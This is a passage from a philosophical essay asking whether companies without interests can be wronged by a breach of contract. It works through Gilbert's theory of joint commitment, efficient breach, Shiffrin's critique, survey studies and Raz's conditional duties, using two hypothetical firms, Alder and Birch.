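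The result is one commitment that applies to both parties together. Gilbert compares it to a string that two people hold taut, which neither can do alone. Alder's duty to deliver and Birch's duty to pay therefore begin at the same moment, and both end if either side breaks the agreement.

*Joint Commitment* (Gilbert 2015) starts with personal decisions to explain why neither party can end the commitment alone. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, then absent-mindedly walks the other way. She has made a mistake, even if she chose the café on a whim, because she hadn't changed her mind. But she can change it whenever she likes. In 1993, Gilbert compared a personal decision to a lock with one key, held by the person who decided. A joint commitment needs a key from every party. Alder's board can vote to sell the parts elsewhere, but it can't by itself undo what Alder and Birch decided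 together.

The parties can agree from the start to make leaving easier. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) describes two friends who meet on Fifth Avenue and walk along together "as long as that suits them both". Either can stop without the other's permission. A contract with a cancellation clause works similarly.

The same article explains where the standing to make demands comes from. José and Marta are walking to the bank when José suddenly stops. Marta can demand an explanation and rebuke him, but it isn't obvious that a bystander can. According to Gilbert, Marta can do this because she is a co-author of the commitment. She helped determine what they both ought to do, so she can rebuke José when he doesn't do it.

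Jonker's objection to the will theory was that we can't tell whether Birch has a moral power to demand the parts unless we already know that Alder owes them to Birch. Co-authorship would give Birch that standing without presupposing the duty. Gilbert's explanation also doesn't require the parties to want what they agreed on. Even if Marta secretly planned to start a quarrel halfway to the bank and José planned to complain about his knee, they would still be jointly committed to getting there.

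In an even purer example, two friends agree that after one of them leaves the room, she will say "Bip" and the other will say "Bop". Presumably neither cares whether this happens, and neither will rely on it. Gilbert thinks the agreement still binds them as any other agreement does. If she is right, an agreement can create a duty even if keeping it serves no interest, so it shouldn't matter that Alder and Birch have none.

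### Can companies make joint commitments?

Gilbert writes about human beings and often refers to their "wills". A joint commitment requires a positive inclination of the will, and the parties must have the concept of being committed together. Someone who thinks that a will requires consciousness can say that Alder and Birch never made an agreement and only acted as if they had.

But Gilbert's conditions seem to concern what the parties decide and communicate more than what they feel. She suggests that a man could make an agreement by email with a woman he knows only by name, by offering to answer all her messages if she answers all of his. If Alder can make decisions in the way French and Pettit describe, it can presumably express readiness to commit itself. Its staff have the concept of an agreement, and its rules for handling orders distinguish plans that Alder may drop on its own from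 those it may drop only with Birch's consent.

Gilbert also allows one party to decide for a whole group if the members have jointly committed themselves to accepting its decisions. For example, Jane can say to Tom, "You decide where we go." This could help explain how a sales director binds Alder, but it would not explain the case of Strudler's electrician well, because he never made such a commitment. It also explains only how members commit their company. The company's commitment to another company still depends on its being an agent that can commit itself.

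A critic could accept all this but deny that agreements involve anything as special as a joint commitment. The American philosopher Michael Bratman describes people who do things together as having intentions that refer to one another and fit together. Klass applies this account to everyday agreements made without a promise, such as agreeing with a friend to read the same book. Breaking such an agreement might still wrong the friend, but Klass suggests that the obligation would come from something else, such as the friend's reliance, an invitation to trust, a duty of reciprocity or the value of the friendship. Most of these sources depend on interests. Alder and Birch can easily have intentions that fit together, so if Bratman's description is complete, their agreement by itself creates no duty. Gilbert replies that everyone takes for granted that each party to an agreement can hold the other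 to it, and that Bratman's description leaves this out.

### Agreements made at gunpoint

On Gilbert's view, coerced agreements also bind. She is arguing against philosophers who reason that a coerced "agreement" isn't a real agreement, because every real agreement creates a moral duty and a coerced one doesn't. She points out that we naturally say "He forced me to agree." The claim that agreements must be voluntary can mean that people must decide to agree, or that they must do so without coercion. If a trickster gets Betty to sign a contract by pretending he wants her autograph, she hasn't decided to agree to anything. If he holds a gun to her head, she may well decide to agree, because it's the sensible thing to do.

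Gilbert's main example is Ben, who agrees to marry Emily while her father points a shotgun at him. Ben then has an obligation, but he may have excellent reasons to break it, and the father may have no moral right to complain if he does. When an intruder makes Emily agree to sit still while he ransacks the house, she should escape as soon as he leaves the room. People who agree to do something wicked also have the standing to demand that the others do their part, but morally they should neither make those demands nor give in to them.

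A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *A Theory of Political Obligation*, calls this perhaps Gilbert's most startling claim. The reviewer explains that a joint commitment binds because of its structure, not because of how it came about or what it aims at. The claim is less startling for agents without interests. People who think coercion cancels Ben's duty usually think so because his father has wronged him. Alder might force Birch to accept a bad deal by threatening to stop all deliveries. The threat would frustrate Birch's goals, but if nothing is bad for Birch, it is hard to see how Alder would have wronged Birch itself. The usual reason for setting the agreement aside would then be missing, unless Alder had wronged the people at Birch who feared for their jobs.

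Gilbert distinguishes two kinds of obligation to explain how something can be an obligation even if people should often ignore it. Sally sees a child fall and break an arm, and ought to help at once. A minute later an elderly man collapses nearby with a heart attack. Sally should now go to him, and Gilbert thinks her obligation to help the child immediately has disappeared. An obligation from an agreement, by contrast, lasts as long as the agreement does. Alder may be right to divert Birch's parts to repair the pumps in a flooded town, but it would still break its agreement with Birch.

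### An obligation, but a moral one?

Gilbert wrote in 2022 that the "ought" of a joint commitment "is not the moral ought", and she set aside the question of whether morality requires people to keep their joint commitments. On her account, Alder would owe Birch the parts in a real sense that doesn't depend on law, which challenges the legal-only account. But the agreement-based account was supposed to show that Alder wrongs Birch morally, and Gilbert's obligations don't show that.

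Gilbert's reason for not calling these obligations moral is also part of her reply to Hume, who doubted that we can will obligations into existence. She thinks his doubts don't apply because he was writing about moral obligations and hers are of another kind. In a review of her book *Rights and Demands* (2018), Gopal Sreenivasan says that she simply assumes we can create obligations this way. He is willing to accept that there are nonmoral obligations, but asks why they should be any easier to create by an act of will. Gilbert can point to Sophia, whose decision made it a mistake to walk away from the café, although nothing else had changed. This makes joint commitments less mysterious, but it also suggests that they may be closer to Sophia's decision than to a moral duty, since she was inconsistent but we wouldn't accuse her of wrongdoing.

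Gilbert argues in her 1993 article that a fact needn't be a moral fact to matter morally. If some cheese will make your guests go blind, that is a plain fact about the cheese, but it means you mustn't serve it. The existence of an agreement might matter in the same way. However, the cheese matters morally because blindness would harm the guests. We could explain why Alder's agreement matters by pointing to Birch's workers and customers, but that explanation relies on people's interests. If we leave those interests out, we need another reason why breaking a joint commitment is morally bad, and Gilbert doubted that conforming to an agreement grounds a further obligation of the kind that Sally has to the child.

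A defender could say that standing is itself morally important. Birch is a co-author of the plan, and by ignoring its demand Alder treats a joint decision as its own. Between people, this is a serious complaint, and most of us would resent such treatment even if we didn't care about the outcome. That is probably why the "Bip" and "Bop" agreement seems to bind. But the friends in that example are people, and each could feel slighted if the other didn't keep the agreement, so we can't tell from their case whether it would matter morally between parties that nobody could slight.

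A better example is two ownerless companies, run entirely by software, that agree to send each other a random number every day at noon. No person uses the numbers or knows about them. One day the first company stops. If Gilbert is right, it has broken its agreement, and the second company has the standing to demand the number. Of these theories, only hers, and perhaps Fried's on the Kantian reading, gives this result without relying on anyone's interests. Yet an engineer who could easily restart the exchange would seem to have no moral reason to do so unless some person was waiting for the numbers.

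## What do contracts between companies show?

Contracts between companies are a more realistic test than two ownerless firms exchanging random numbers. Courts routinely enforce intercompany contracts, and legal scholars have long argued about why they should. Scholars on opposite sides agree that nobody has to respect a company for its own sake, but they draw very different conclusions from that.

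### Contract as a form of respect

Most theories of promising look at what a promise does for each party separately, such as giving the promisee assurance. In *Contract and Collaboration*, Markovits (2004) thinks they overlook the relationship that a promise creates. He begins with truth-telling, which lets the listener share the speaker's view of a matter. A lie prevents the two from considering the matter together, because the liar knows something that the listener doesn't. He connects this to Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means but always also as ends. He reads the principle as forbidding us to act on rules that the other person couldn't accept, or to pursue aims that they can't share.

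Markovits argues that the parties to a contract form this sort of community even though each usually wants as much of the gain as it can get. In his view, the value lies in the form of their relationship, whatever their aims. A woman who sells her car to a stranger may bargain hard, but in making and keeping the contract she treats him as someone with his own point of view. Markovits calls this thin kind of community "collaboration".

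But he doesn't think that companies can collaborate. He writes that organisations "should be treated precisely as mere means", and anyone who treats one as an end in itself is presumably making a moral mistake. If he is right, respect can't explain why Alder owes Birch the parts, because Alder owes Birch no respect.

Markovits is inclined to reject the suggestion that the people behind the companies collaborate instead, whether those people are the owners, who gain or lose from the contract, or the staff who negotiate it. Alder made its promise to Birch, not to the shareholders who profit from it or the purchasing director who hears it. They are like the elderly parents in Roth's example, who missed a visit promised to their son. He makes exceptions for very small businesses, such as an electrician who has incorporated, because dealing with the business may amount to dealing with her. He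 also notes that acting through a company doesn't excuse people who mean to hurt someone. If Alder's sales director held back the parts to get an old rival at Birch fired, he would be harming the rival deliberately.

Markovits thinks that companies should be able to bind themselves by contract, but that their agreements are so unlike agreements between people that they need a different explanation.

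### Contract as a source of wealth

In *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, Schwartz and Scott (2003) sort sales into four pairings by whether the seller and the buyer are firms or individuals. They argue that family law, property law, consumer law and employment law deal with most contracts that involve an individual, so contract law is mainly about sales between firms. They define a firm as a company with at least five employees or certain kinds of partnership, which excludes a gift shop that a retired teacher runs on her own.

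They think the law on contracts between firms should help the parties create as much joint wealth as possible, and do nothing else. They quickly dismiss the idea that it should protect the parties' freedom or uphold the morality of promising. Firms, they write, are "artificial persons whose autonomy the state need not respect on moral grounds".

Schwartz and Scott use an example to show why the state should make a firm keep its word. A seller can make a standard product for $40, which is worth $50 to the buyer, or a special version for $50, which is worth $80 to this buyer and nothing to anyone else. The special version would create $30 of value instead of $10, so the firms agree on it at a price of $65, which gives each of them $15. But once the seller has spent its $50, the buyer can refuse to pay more than $40. The seller would lose $10 by accepting and $50 by refusing, so it would accept.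 A sensible seller will expect this and make the standard product. If a court will enforce the $65 price, the seller can safely make the special version, and both firms are better off.

This explains why a law of contract is useful without assuming that either firm morally owes the other anything. Sometimes even the law is unnecessary. A firm that could make an extra $100 by breaking a contract will keep it if the other firm would respond by taking away $200 worth of future business. Alder might deliver on time only because Birch is a regular customer.

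However, the argument is about what courts should do, so it is compatible with the legal-only account but doesn't prove it. A useful rule can also protect something that one party really owes another. For example, laws against theft are good for trade and also protect people from a wrong.

### A better offer

Suppose Cedar offers Alder $90,000 for the parts after Alder has agreed to sell them to Birch for $50,000. Alder sells to Cedar and pays Birch $20,000 in damages, which is what Birch would have gained from delivery. Alder makes a profit of $30,000 instead of $10,000, and Birch has $20,000 either way. Lawyers call this an efficient breach. The table compares it with other outcomes, leaving aside Cedar's gain and any legal fees.

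| What happens | Alder's gain | Birch's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder delivers to Birch | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Alder sells to Cedar and pays Birch damages | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Alder sells to Cedar and pays Birch nothing | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Alder delivers, and Birch resells to Cedar | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Birch releases Alder, and they split the extra gain | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |

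Schwartz and Scott argue that contract law needn't take account of how firms divide such gains. Most firms both buy and sell, so a rule that favoured buyers would help a firm in some deals and hurt it in others. Investors also tend to spread their money across many firms. Suppose an investor owns 1 per cent of Alder and 1 per cent of Birch. If Alder delivers, her share of the gains is $100 from Alder and $200 from Birch. If Alder sells to Cedar and pays damages, she gets $300 from Alder and $200 from Birch. If Alder sells to Cedar and pays nothing, she gets $500 from Alder and nothing from Birch. She wants the parts to go to Cedar, but she doesn't then care whether Alder pays Birch, because she gets $500 in total either way.

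She would still want a rule that made Alder pay. Suppose Cedar had offered only $60,000. Without damages, Alder would earn $20,000 by selling to Cedar and $10,000 by delivering to Birch, so it would have a reason to sell to Cedar even though the parts are worth $70,000 to Birch. If Alder had to pay $20,000 in damages, it would earn nothing by selling to Cedar and would do better to deliver to Birch. For this investor, damages are a way of getting parts to whoever can use them best, and they don't make up for anything Birch has suffered.

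Markovits replies that this picture has only one real party. If the same investor stands behind both firms, she is just using them to do business with herself, whereas a contract needs two separate parties. Mary was in the same position when she owned all of both companies.

The reply is a good one against anyone who thinks efficiency explains why Alder owes the parts *to Birch*. But the perfectly diversified investor is an idealisation. If a single family owns Alder and a pension fund owns Birch, it matters a lot to the owners which company gets the $20,000, so there are two parties again. These owners are people, though, and Markovits has already said that Alder's promise isn't addressed to them. Birch itself could be the second party only if it were more than a separate set of accounts.

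### Does a theory of contract have to cover companies?

Leib (2005), in *On Collaboration, Organizations, and Conciliation in the General Theory of Contract*, complains that both sides have picked the contracts that suit their theories. He thinks a general theory must cover contracts between people, between organisations, and between a person and an organisation. Most contracts that people make are of the last kind, such as those for bank accounts, credit cards and jobs. Even when two people trade on eBay, one of Markovits's examples of contracts between individuals, each also has a contract with eBay.

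Leib informally counted the main cases in two textbooks used by American law students. In one, 66 cases were between individuals, 63 were mixed and 14 were between organisations (a total of 143, though he gives 148). In the other, the figures were 25, 38 and 40. These counts make it hard to maintain that contracts between companies are a marginal topic in law. But they don't show whether a single moral principle explains all three kinds of contract, and a defender of Markovits could accept that his theory covers only one.

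Mixed contracts may be the most useful for deciding what Alder owes Birch. Suppose a woman borrows $5,000 from a bank and promises to repay it. If she would wrong the bank by keeping the money, then an agent without interests can have a moral claim, and it would be hard to deny Birch one. If she would wrong only the bank's owners and depositors, then presumably Alder can wrong only Birch's shareholders, not Birch itself. Markovits thinks that neither his theory nor the economic one explains mixed contracts satisfactorily, and Leib agrees that nobody has yet worked out what principle governs them.

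The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen suggested a practical response in *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986). As Leib describes it, the remedy for a breach would depend on whether a person or an organisation broke the contract, and on whether the other party was a person or an organisation. Such a law might make a dressmaking company hand over a bride's wedding dress but let Alder pay Birch money instead of performing. Dan-Cohen also held that autonomy matters to organisations' contracts only where the organisations serve the autonomy of individuals, so he would not protect Birch's freedom for Birch's own sake.

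Different remedies don't necessarily reflect different duties, however. Courts are reluctant to order people to carry out their contracts partly because it can be domineering to force someone to work for another person. As the philosopher Seana Shiffrin points out, this objection hardly applies to a company that only has to hand over manufactured goods. So the fact that Alder is a company could be a reason to make it deliver, even if Birch has a weaker moral claim than a person would, or none.

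### The economists' view of the firm

Both sides in the original dispute treat a company as an artificial person and conclude that its freedom has no moral importance. Oman (2005), in *Corporations and Autonomy Theories of Contract*, objects that they assume a view of the corporation that conflicts with economics. This is awkward for Schwartz and Scott, whose own theory is economic. Oman thinks the economic picture of the firm is quite compatible with theories based on autonomy, and would like a single theory that combines autonomy with efficiency.

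One common economic model treats the firm as a set of contracts. On this model, Birch is just a set of agreements among investors, managers and workers. These people used their freedom to do business this way, and Alder has interfered with their plans, so we can't dismiss the interference by saying that Birch is an artificial person whose freedom doesn't matter. But the model also implies that nobody can wrong Birch itself, because a set of contracts can't be wronged.

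The economist Ronald Coase argued that a firm tends to grow until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as making a contract on the open market. Suppose Alder finds it cheaper to buy Birch than to keep negotiating with it. The same workers then send the same parts to the same machines, but on a manager's orders. If the manager diverts a batch to Cedar, few people will say that one department has wronged another. Anyone who thinks that Alder could wrong Birch before the merger has to explain why a change of ownership makes this difference. The obvious explanation is that different owners used to stand to gain or lose, but this again relies on people's interests. A supporter of Gilbert's theory could say instead that the merger turned two agents with a joint commitment into a single agent.

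*Contracts between Legal Persons* (Kornhauser and MacLeod, 2010) defines a legal person as any individual, firm or government agency that has the right to make binding agreements, and assumes that it has well-defined goals. An agent without interests could easily meet that description. Economists can therefore analyse much of what companies do with contracts without deciding whether anything is good or bad for a company. But because this approach treats people and companies alike, it can't be used to determine whether breaking a contract with a person is wrong in a way that breaking one with a company isn't.

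### Does paying damages remove the wrong?

Birch may still have a complaint after Alder has sold the parts to Cedar and paid Birch. Shiffrin (2007), in *The Divergence of Contract and Promise*, argues that paying money is not morally enough. People who have promised to do something must do it, unless the promisee agrees to take money instead or there is a good reason why performing has become impossible or very difficult. American contract law usually requires only the money, and it doesn't normally punish a deliberate breach. It even expects Birch to look for another supplier to keep its losses down. Shiffrin finds it distasteful to give the promisee work that the promisor's wrongdoing has made necessary.

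Holmes answered that a contract is a promise to perform or pay damages, so on his reading Alder has kept its promise. Shiffrin replies that someone who says they will do something but remains free to drop it for a better offer has only stated an intention, not made a promise. She also denies that people can agree in advance that breaking a promise won't be wrong. The promisee can forgive the breach afterwards, but forgiving it means recognising that it was wrong.

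Her objection is convincing when the supposed promise lets the company out whenever it changes its mind. It is weaker against a contract that plainly says Alder will either deliver the parts or pay $20,000 by Friday, because that contract still commits Alder to doing one or the other, and Alder would keep it by paying. But Alder's actual agreement was to deliver. If both sides understood it that way, Alder broke it, even though a court would order Alder only to pay money.

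The table also shows that the parts could have reached Cedar without any breach. Alder could have asked Birch to release it, or delivered the parts and let Birch resell them. Schwartz and Scott assume that firms can reach efficient trades by renegotiating. The breach let Alder avoid asking, and it changed who made the decision and who received the extra $20,000. In Gilbert's terms, Alder made alone a decision that required both companies' agreement. Birch could complain about this even after cashing the cheque. But if nothing is good or bad for Birch, missing out on the $20,000 did not harm it, so its complaint has to be that it should have had a say.

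Many economists would reply that a breach which makes some companies richer and none poorer is a good thing. Shiffrin argues that a decent person can't accept this as a justification, because such a person can't believe both that promises bind us when better offers come along and that a slightly better offer justifies breaking one. She applies the same argument to the milder view that the breach is wrong but contract law should encourage it for the sake of the economy. The argument is strong if contracts are morally binding promises, but it can't show that Alder's contract is one, and on the legal-only account it isn't.

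Alder's directors might say they had no choice, because their duty was to make money for the shareholders. Shiffrin thinks whether they are right probably makes little practical difference. The directors could defend keeping the contract on the grounds that a reputation for breaking contracts may be expensive. Many American states also allow or require directors to consider the interests of others, including those the company has contracts with.

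### Promises made through people

Shiffrin thinks a breach between companies is usually less serious than one between people, because a person matters in a way that an economic construct doesn't, and a company may not feel the insult as sharply. She also has some sympathy for a company that would be at a severe disadvantage if it kept its contracts while its competitors freely broke theirs. But she thinks breaches between companies still matter, at least sometimes.

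Shiffrin's main reason is that companies make promises through people. When Alder's sales director tells Birch's purchasing director, "I promise you'll have the parts tomorrow," he asks for her trust. He isn't allowed to lie to her just because they both represent companies, and Shiffrin asks why the rules for promising should be any different. One difference is that a lie would deceive the purchasing director, whereas Alder's board might later decide to sell the parts to Cedar without having deceived anyone. Shiffrin answers that the people who decide to break the promise inherit the commitment their representative made. This explains why the board can't disown what the sales director said, but it doesn't show that the board wrongs Birch. Shiffrin also accepts that such promises aren't personal promises to the staff who receive them.

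Shiffrin also worries about the people who work under a system like this. It asks them to take promises seriously at home but to treat them at work as something they can pay to break, which she finds dispiriting. Markovits has a similar concern, because staff who negotiate for their companies form nearly the same intentions towards each other as people who make contracts for themselves, and they often feel personally involved. He cites a 1963 study by Stewart Macaulay, who found that businesspeople often preferred a handshake or "a man's word" to a fully detailed contract. If the law encouraged them to break their companies' agreements whenever that was profitable, they might become less reliable in their own. This would give Alder a good reason to deliver, but only because of the effect on people who depend on one another's promises. Birch would matter only because the promise happened to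 be made to it.

### Can companies set the price of a breach?

Companies could avoid some of these arguments by agreeing in advance what a breach will cost, but courts limit their freedom to do so. *Deregulating Contracts* (Schwartz and Sepe, 2026) discusses a well-known American case, *Lake River v. Carborundum*. Lake River agreed to bag a mineral for Carborundum, which guaranteed to send at least 22,500 tons over three years and to pay for any shortfall. Carborundum sent 12,000 tons, and Lake River claimed $241,000 for the other 10,500. The judge, Richard Posner, refused to enforce the guarantee because Lake River would have received the full price for tons it never had to bag, and so would have earned more than if Carborundum had kept the contract. That made the payment a penalty, which American courts don't enforce. Schwartz and Sepe think Posner misread the deal, because 22,500 tons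 was only a minimum and the companies hadn't necessarily expected to stop there.

The same rule would restrict Alder and Birch. Suppose they agreed that Alder would pay $40,000 if it sold the parts elsewhere. A court might well refuse to enforce this, because Birch would have gained only $20,000 from delivery. Some courts, however, have recently awarded the victim of a breach the profit that the other side made from it. On the simplest way of counting, this would also give Birch $40,000, the same as if it had taken the parts and resold them to Cedar.

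Schwartz and Sepe argue, partly on moral grounds, that courts should let commercial parties choose their own remedies. Courts already let the parties decide what to trade, even if one of them makes a terrible bargain. The parties use the same power to take on obligations when they choose a remedy, so courts should respect that choice too. The comparison seems right, because any reason to respect Birch's decision to buy 1,000 parts applies equally to its decision about what should happen if they don't arrive.

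But the comparison doesn't show that there is any moral reason to respect either decision. Schwartz and Sepe describe autonomy as "self-authorship", and it isn't obvious that a company has a self. They report that economists see corporations as artificial persons with no desire for a flourishing life. Their argument about fairness is easier to connect to people. Large companies can often get around the restrictions by rewriting other terms of the contract, while weaker and occasional traders lack the money or knowledge to do so. Many of those traders presumably run businesses so small that restricting the business restricts its owner.

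### What do people think of companies that break contracts?

These arguments rely heavily on what seems wrong to the people making them, and psychologists have studied whether others share their reactions. Haran (2013), in *A person-organization discontinuity in contract perception*, compared how people view contracts made by individuals and by organisations. People associated an individual's contract more strongly with a promise. They saw a moral wrong when an individual broke a contract, but were more inclined to see the same behaviour by an organisation as a legitimate business decision. Wording the contract as a promise eliminated the difference. So people seem to assume that a company's contract isn't a promise unless something in it suggests otherwise, rather than that companies can't make promises.

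However, people aren't lenient towards companies in general. Jago and Pfeffer asked 735 adults in six countries and 129 students at an American university to rate ten kinds of misconduct, such as breaking import laws and polluting a stream, from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning less ethical. Some participants read that individuals had done these things, and others read that businesses had. The international group rated the businesses at 3.92 on average and the individuals at 3.72. The students' averages were 3.80 and 3.45. In another experiment, 200 American adults read five short news stories about either "Bill" or a company called "NatCo", including one about underpaying a plumber for contract work. These participants also judged the company more harshly. The researchers attribute the difference to people's beliefs that organisations do more harm, even when they don't, and deserve more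 blame.

Most of the misconduct in this study had nothing to do with breaking a contract, so the study neither repeats nor refutes the earlier one. The two sets of results may be compatible, since people may excuse a company that breaks a commercial agreement but not one that hurts the public. The effects-based account would explain that pattern, but so would the view that companies which deal with each other accept the risk of a breach.

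The Max Planck Institute's *Morality, Compensation and the Contractual Obligation* describes online surveys in which most people didn't regard a breach as immoral if the injured party received compensation. Without compensation, they often judged the breach by its consequences, and cared more about whether the outcome was unjust than whether it was inefficient. Many of them would presumably disagree with Shiffrin and see nothing wrong with Alder's sale to Cedar.

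A breach can still make someone feel like a fool. In *Breach Is For Suckers*, Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2010) studied what makes people feel that the other side has taken advantage of them. They define a sucker partly as someone who agreed to the deal and believes the other party is profiting from their loss. Birch's purchasing director might well feel this way if she turned down another supplier because she trusted Alder, but Birch itself can only record what happened.

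Alder can wrong Birch only if a company can be wronged as well as do wrong. According to Jago and Pfeffer, Rai and Diermeier (2015) argued that people see organisations as able to act but not to feel. People therefore get angry at organisations that behave badly, but have little sympathy for organisations that are victims. This view of organisations is close to the idea of an agent without interests. But sympathy is a poor guide to who has been wronged. Few of us would feel sorry for a billionaire whose gardener overcharged him by $20, but most of us would say the gardener had cheated him.

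People's reactions to a company also depend on how it is described. *The Morality of Organization* reports that people assigned responsibility differently depending on whether they read about an organisation or about its members. The difference shrank when the description made clear that the members controlled the outcome. Ethical Systems' *Corporations Are More Insect than Person* covers five studies by Strohminger and Jordan, with thousands of online participants. A company's behaviour and the way people talked about it affected how human it seemed and how much people trusted it. Such impressions are not good evidence about duties, because advertising could improve people's impression of Birch without strengthening its claim to the parts.

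The experiments are more useful for testing claims about what everyone finds obvious. Many people see a company's breach as ordinary business, but the word "promise" changes their minds. Anyone who says that any breach plainly wrongs the other party, or that it's always just business, has to explain these results. But even unanimous answers wouldn't settle what Alder owes Birch. People who read about a company like NatCo may picture its owners, staff and customers. To find out whether they think anyone can wrong the company itself, researchers would have to describe one without any such people.

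## Can every duty between such agents depend on agreement?

Suppose Alder breaks into the computers of Elm, a company with which it has never dealt or exchanged promises, and deletes Elm's order book. If agents without interests owe one another only what they have agreed to, Alder had no duty to Elm itself and so hasn't wronged it, though it has broken the law and probably wronged Elm's owners and staff.

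Some people will accept this, because an entity with no welfare doesn't obviously need protection from strangers. Others will think that if Alder can wrong Birch by keeping some machine parts, it can certainly wrong Elm by wrecking its business. The agreement-based account doesn't settle the matter, because someone can believe that agreements create duties without believing that all duties come from agreements.

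### Three claims about agreement

Here x stands for something Alder might do, such as delivering the parts. A(x) means "Alder and Birch have agreed that Alder will do x", and O(x) means "Alder owes it to Birch to do x". The arrow means "if ... then".

| Claim | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger claim | A(x) → O(x) | If they have agreed that Alder will deliver, Alder owes Birch the delivery |
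| Standing-duty claim | O(A(x) → x) | Alder owes Birch this: to deliver if they have agreed that it will |
| Agreement-only claim | O(x) → A(x) | Alder owes Birch something only if they have agreed to it |

The three claims have different implications for the day before Alder and Birch first speak. The trigger claim alone doesn't settle whether Alder owes Birch anything that day. If the standing-duty claim is true, Alder already has a duty to Birch, but it doesn't require any action yet, and Alder could comply with it forever by never agreeing to anything. If the agreement-only claim is true, Alder has no duties to Birch that day, not even a duty to leave Birch's computers alone.

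Raz makes part of this distinction in a footnote, where he separates a future duty, which will exist if some condition is met, from a conditional duty, which already exists. His example of a conditional duty is an employee's duty to follow the employer's instructions about the job. The employee has this duty before the employer gives any instructions, and each instruction then settles what the duty requires. Raz thinks promising works the same way, in that we already have an obligation to do whatever we promise, and making a promise activates it.

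A duty can depend on a condition that isn't anyone's act. A caretaker may have a duty to close the windows if it rains, but the rain has no power over the caretaker. For Raz, the employer does have a power, because the reason the duty depends on the employer's instructions is that being able to activate it at will serves the employer's interest. He explains promises similarly. Since he values companies' interests only as a means, any standing duty that Alder has to keep its agreements must rest on what is good for people.

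### Why the duty to keep agreements can't come from an agreement

A standing duty to keep agreements is a counterexample to the agreement-only claim, unless the parties have agreed to keep their agreements. Suppose Alder and Birch sign a framework contract on Monday whose only clause commits them to keeping any agreements they make, and on Tuesday they agree on the sale. If Alder's board asks why it should honour Tuesday's agreement, we can point to Monday's. But the board can then ask why it should honour Monday's, and an agreement signed on Sunday would raise the same question. In symbols, the duty O(A(x) → x) would have to come from the agreement A(A(x) → x), which binds Alder only if Alder already has a duty to keep agreements. Either the series of agreements never ends, or it ends with one that binds for some other reason.

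States have signed something like Monday's contract. Article 26 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) makes every treaty in force binding on its parties. But the convention is itself a treaty, so it can't be the reason why treaties bind. Its preamble describes the rule *pacta sunt servanda* (Latin for "agreements must be kept") as already "universally recognized". The convention came into force only in 1980 and doesn't apply to treaties made before then, yet nobody thought states had been free to ignore those. The preamble to the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986), a similar treaty covering agreements made by international organisations, also describes the rule as universally recognised.

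A good reply to this argument is to accept the trigger claim and reject the standing duty. Before Birch accepts Alder's offer, Birch has a power in Hohfeld's sense and Alder has no duty. "Agreements create duties" would then be a truth about what agreements do, and nobody would owe anything until someone made one. This stops the regress without adding a duty that nobody agreed to.

The reply works, but it shows that the agreement-only claim can explain little. If agreements create duties, Alder and Birch didn't make that true by agreeing. We still need to know why agreements create duties and coin tosses don't. The usual explanations appeal to interests that Birch lacks. Gilbert's theory of joint commitment doesn't appeal to such interests, but she declines to call the resulting obligation moral.

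Social contract theories have a similar problem. John Locke took the duty to keep agreements for granted, whereas Thomas Hobbes tried to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that explaining this duty by an actual agreement would be circular, but that a social contract can also be a theoretical device for finding which rules it would be rational or fair for everyone to accept. If Alder ought to follow a rule because it would have been rational to accept it, that fact explains the duty without any agreement.

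### What an agreement needs in order to bind

We usually think an agreement binds only if nobody used force or fraud to get it. Suppose Alder threatens to cut the power cable to Birch's factory unless Birch agrees to pay $80,000 for the parts, which are worth $70,000 to Birch, and Birch signs. Birch doesn't owe the money, unless Gilbert is right that coerced agreements bind too. This might suggest that Alder already had a duty not to threaten Birch.

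That doesn't follow, since a contract may be invalid because nobody signed it, even though nobody has a duty to sign contracts. Freedom from force could be another condition of this kind, and then force would invalidate an agreement without wronging the other side. If Alder threatens Birch but gives up when Birch refuses to sign, there is no agreement to invalidate, so on the agreement-only claim Alder has not wronged Birch. Most people would say that attempted extortion is wrong even if it fails, but they may be thinking of the factory workers who would have been left in the dark.

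Raz thinks the power to promise always comes with duties on other people. They must not force someone to promise, induce them by improper means, or prevent them from promising, for example by denying them any way to communicate. He bases these duties on the same interest that grounds the power, so nobody can have the power without the protection. If this applied to Birch, the agreement-only claim would be false of every agent that can make binding agreements, because each would have, before it agreed to anything, a claim not to be forced into promising. However, the interest is in forming special bonds with others, and Birch has no such interest. Rawls's theory of promising also requires a promise to be voluntary and deliberate, but it rests on fairness to people.

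The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* treats force more severely than fraud. If one state tricks another into signing a treaty, or bribes the other's representative, the wronged state may invoke this to escape the treaty. It loses this right if it learns the truth and then agrees to carry on. But a treaty is void if one state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter, and the victim can't rescue it by accepting it afterwards. If these rules only protected each state's control over its own commitments, it would be natural to let the victim decide in both cases. The rule on force apparently protects something else as well, such as peace. It also presupposes that some uses of force are already unlawful. Someone who accepts the agreement-only claim can answer that nearly all states agreed not to use force when they joined the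 United Nations. But this makes the ban on conquest depend on membership, and few people think it would be all right to invade a state that had never joined.

### Where does the bargaining start?

An agreement also needs a starting point, which is what each side has if the talks fail. Suppose Alder and Birch always split the gain from a deal equally. The parts cost $40,000 to make and are worth $70,000 to Birch, so the companies would set the price at $55,000 and gain $15,000 each.

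Suppose that before the talks begin, Alder takes a mould from Birch's factory. The mould is worth $12,000 to Birch and nothing to Alder, which offers to return it as part of the deal. Counting from just after the theft, the deal is worth $42,000, so each company gains $21,000. But Birch lost $12,000 in the theft, so overall it gains only $9,000. The theft has moved $6,000 from Birch to Alder, although nobody used force or lied during the talks and both companies were better off signing than refusing.

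To call this deal unfair, we have to compare it with the companies' positions before the theft, which means treating the mould as Birch's before they had agreed on anything. The companies could first agree on who owns what, but those talks would need a starting point too.

### Gauthier's argument from rational bargaining

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive both the duty to keep agreements and a fair starting point from rational self-interest, most fully in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His theory seems well suited to companies, because it requires agents to have preferences but not feelings. He wanted to answer Hobbes's "Foole", who thinks there is no reason to keep an agreement unless doing so is in one's interest. Esmaeili (2021) sets out the argument step by step in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*.

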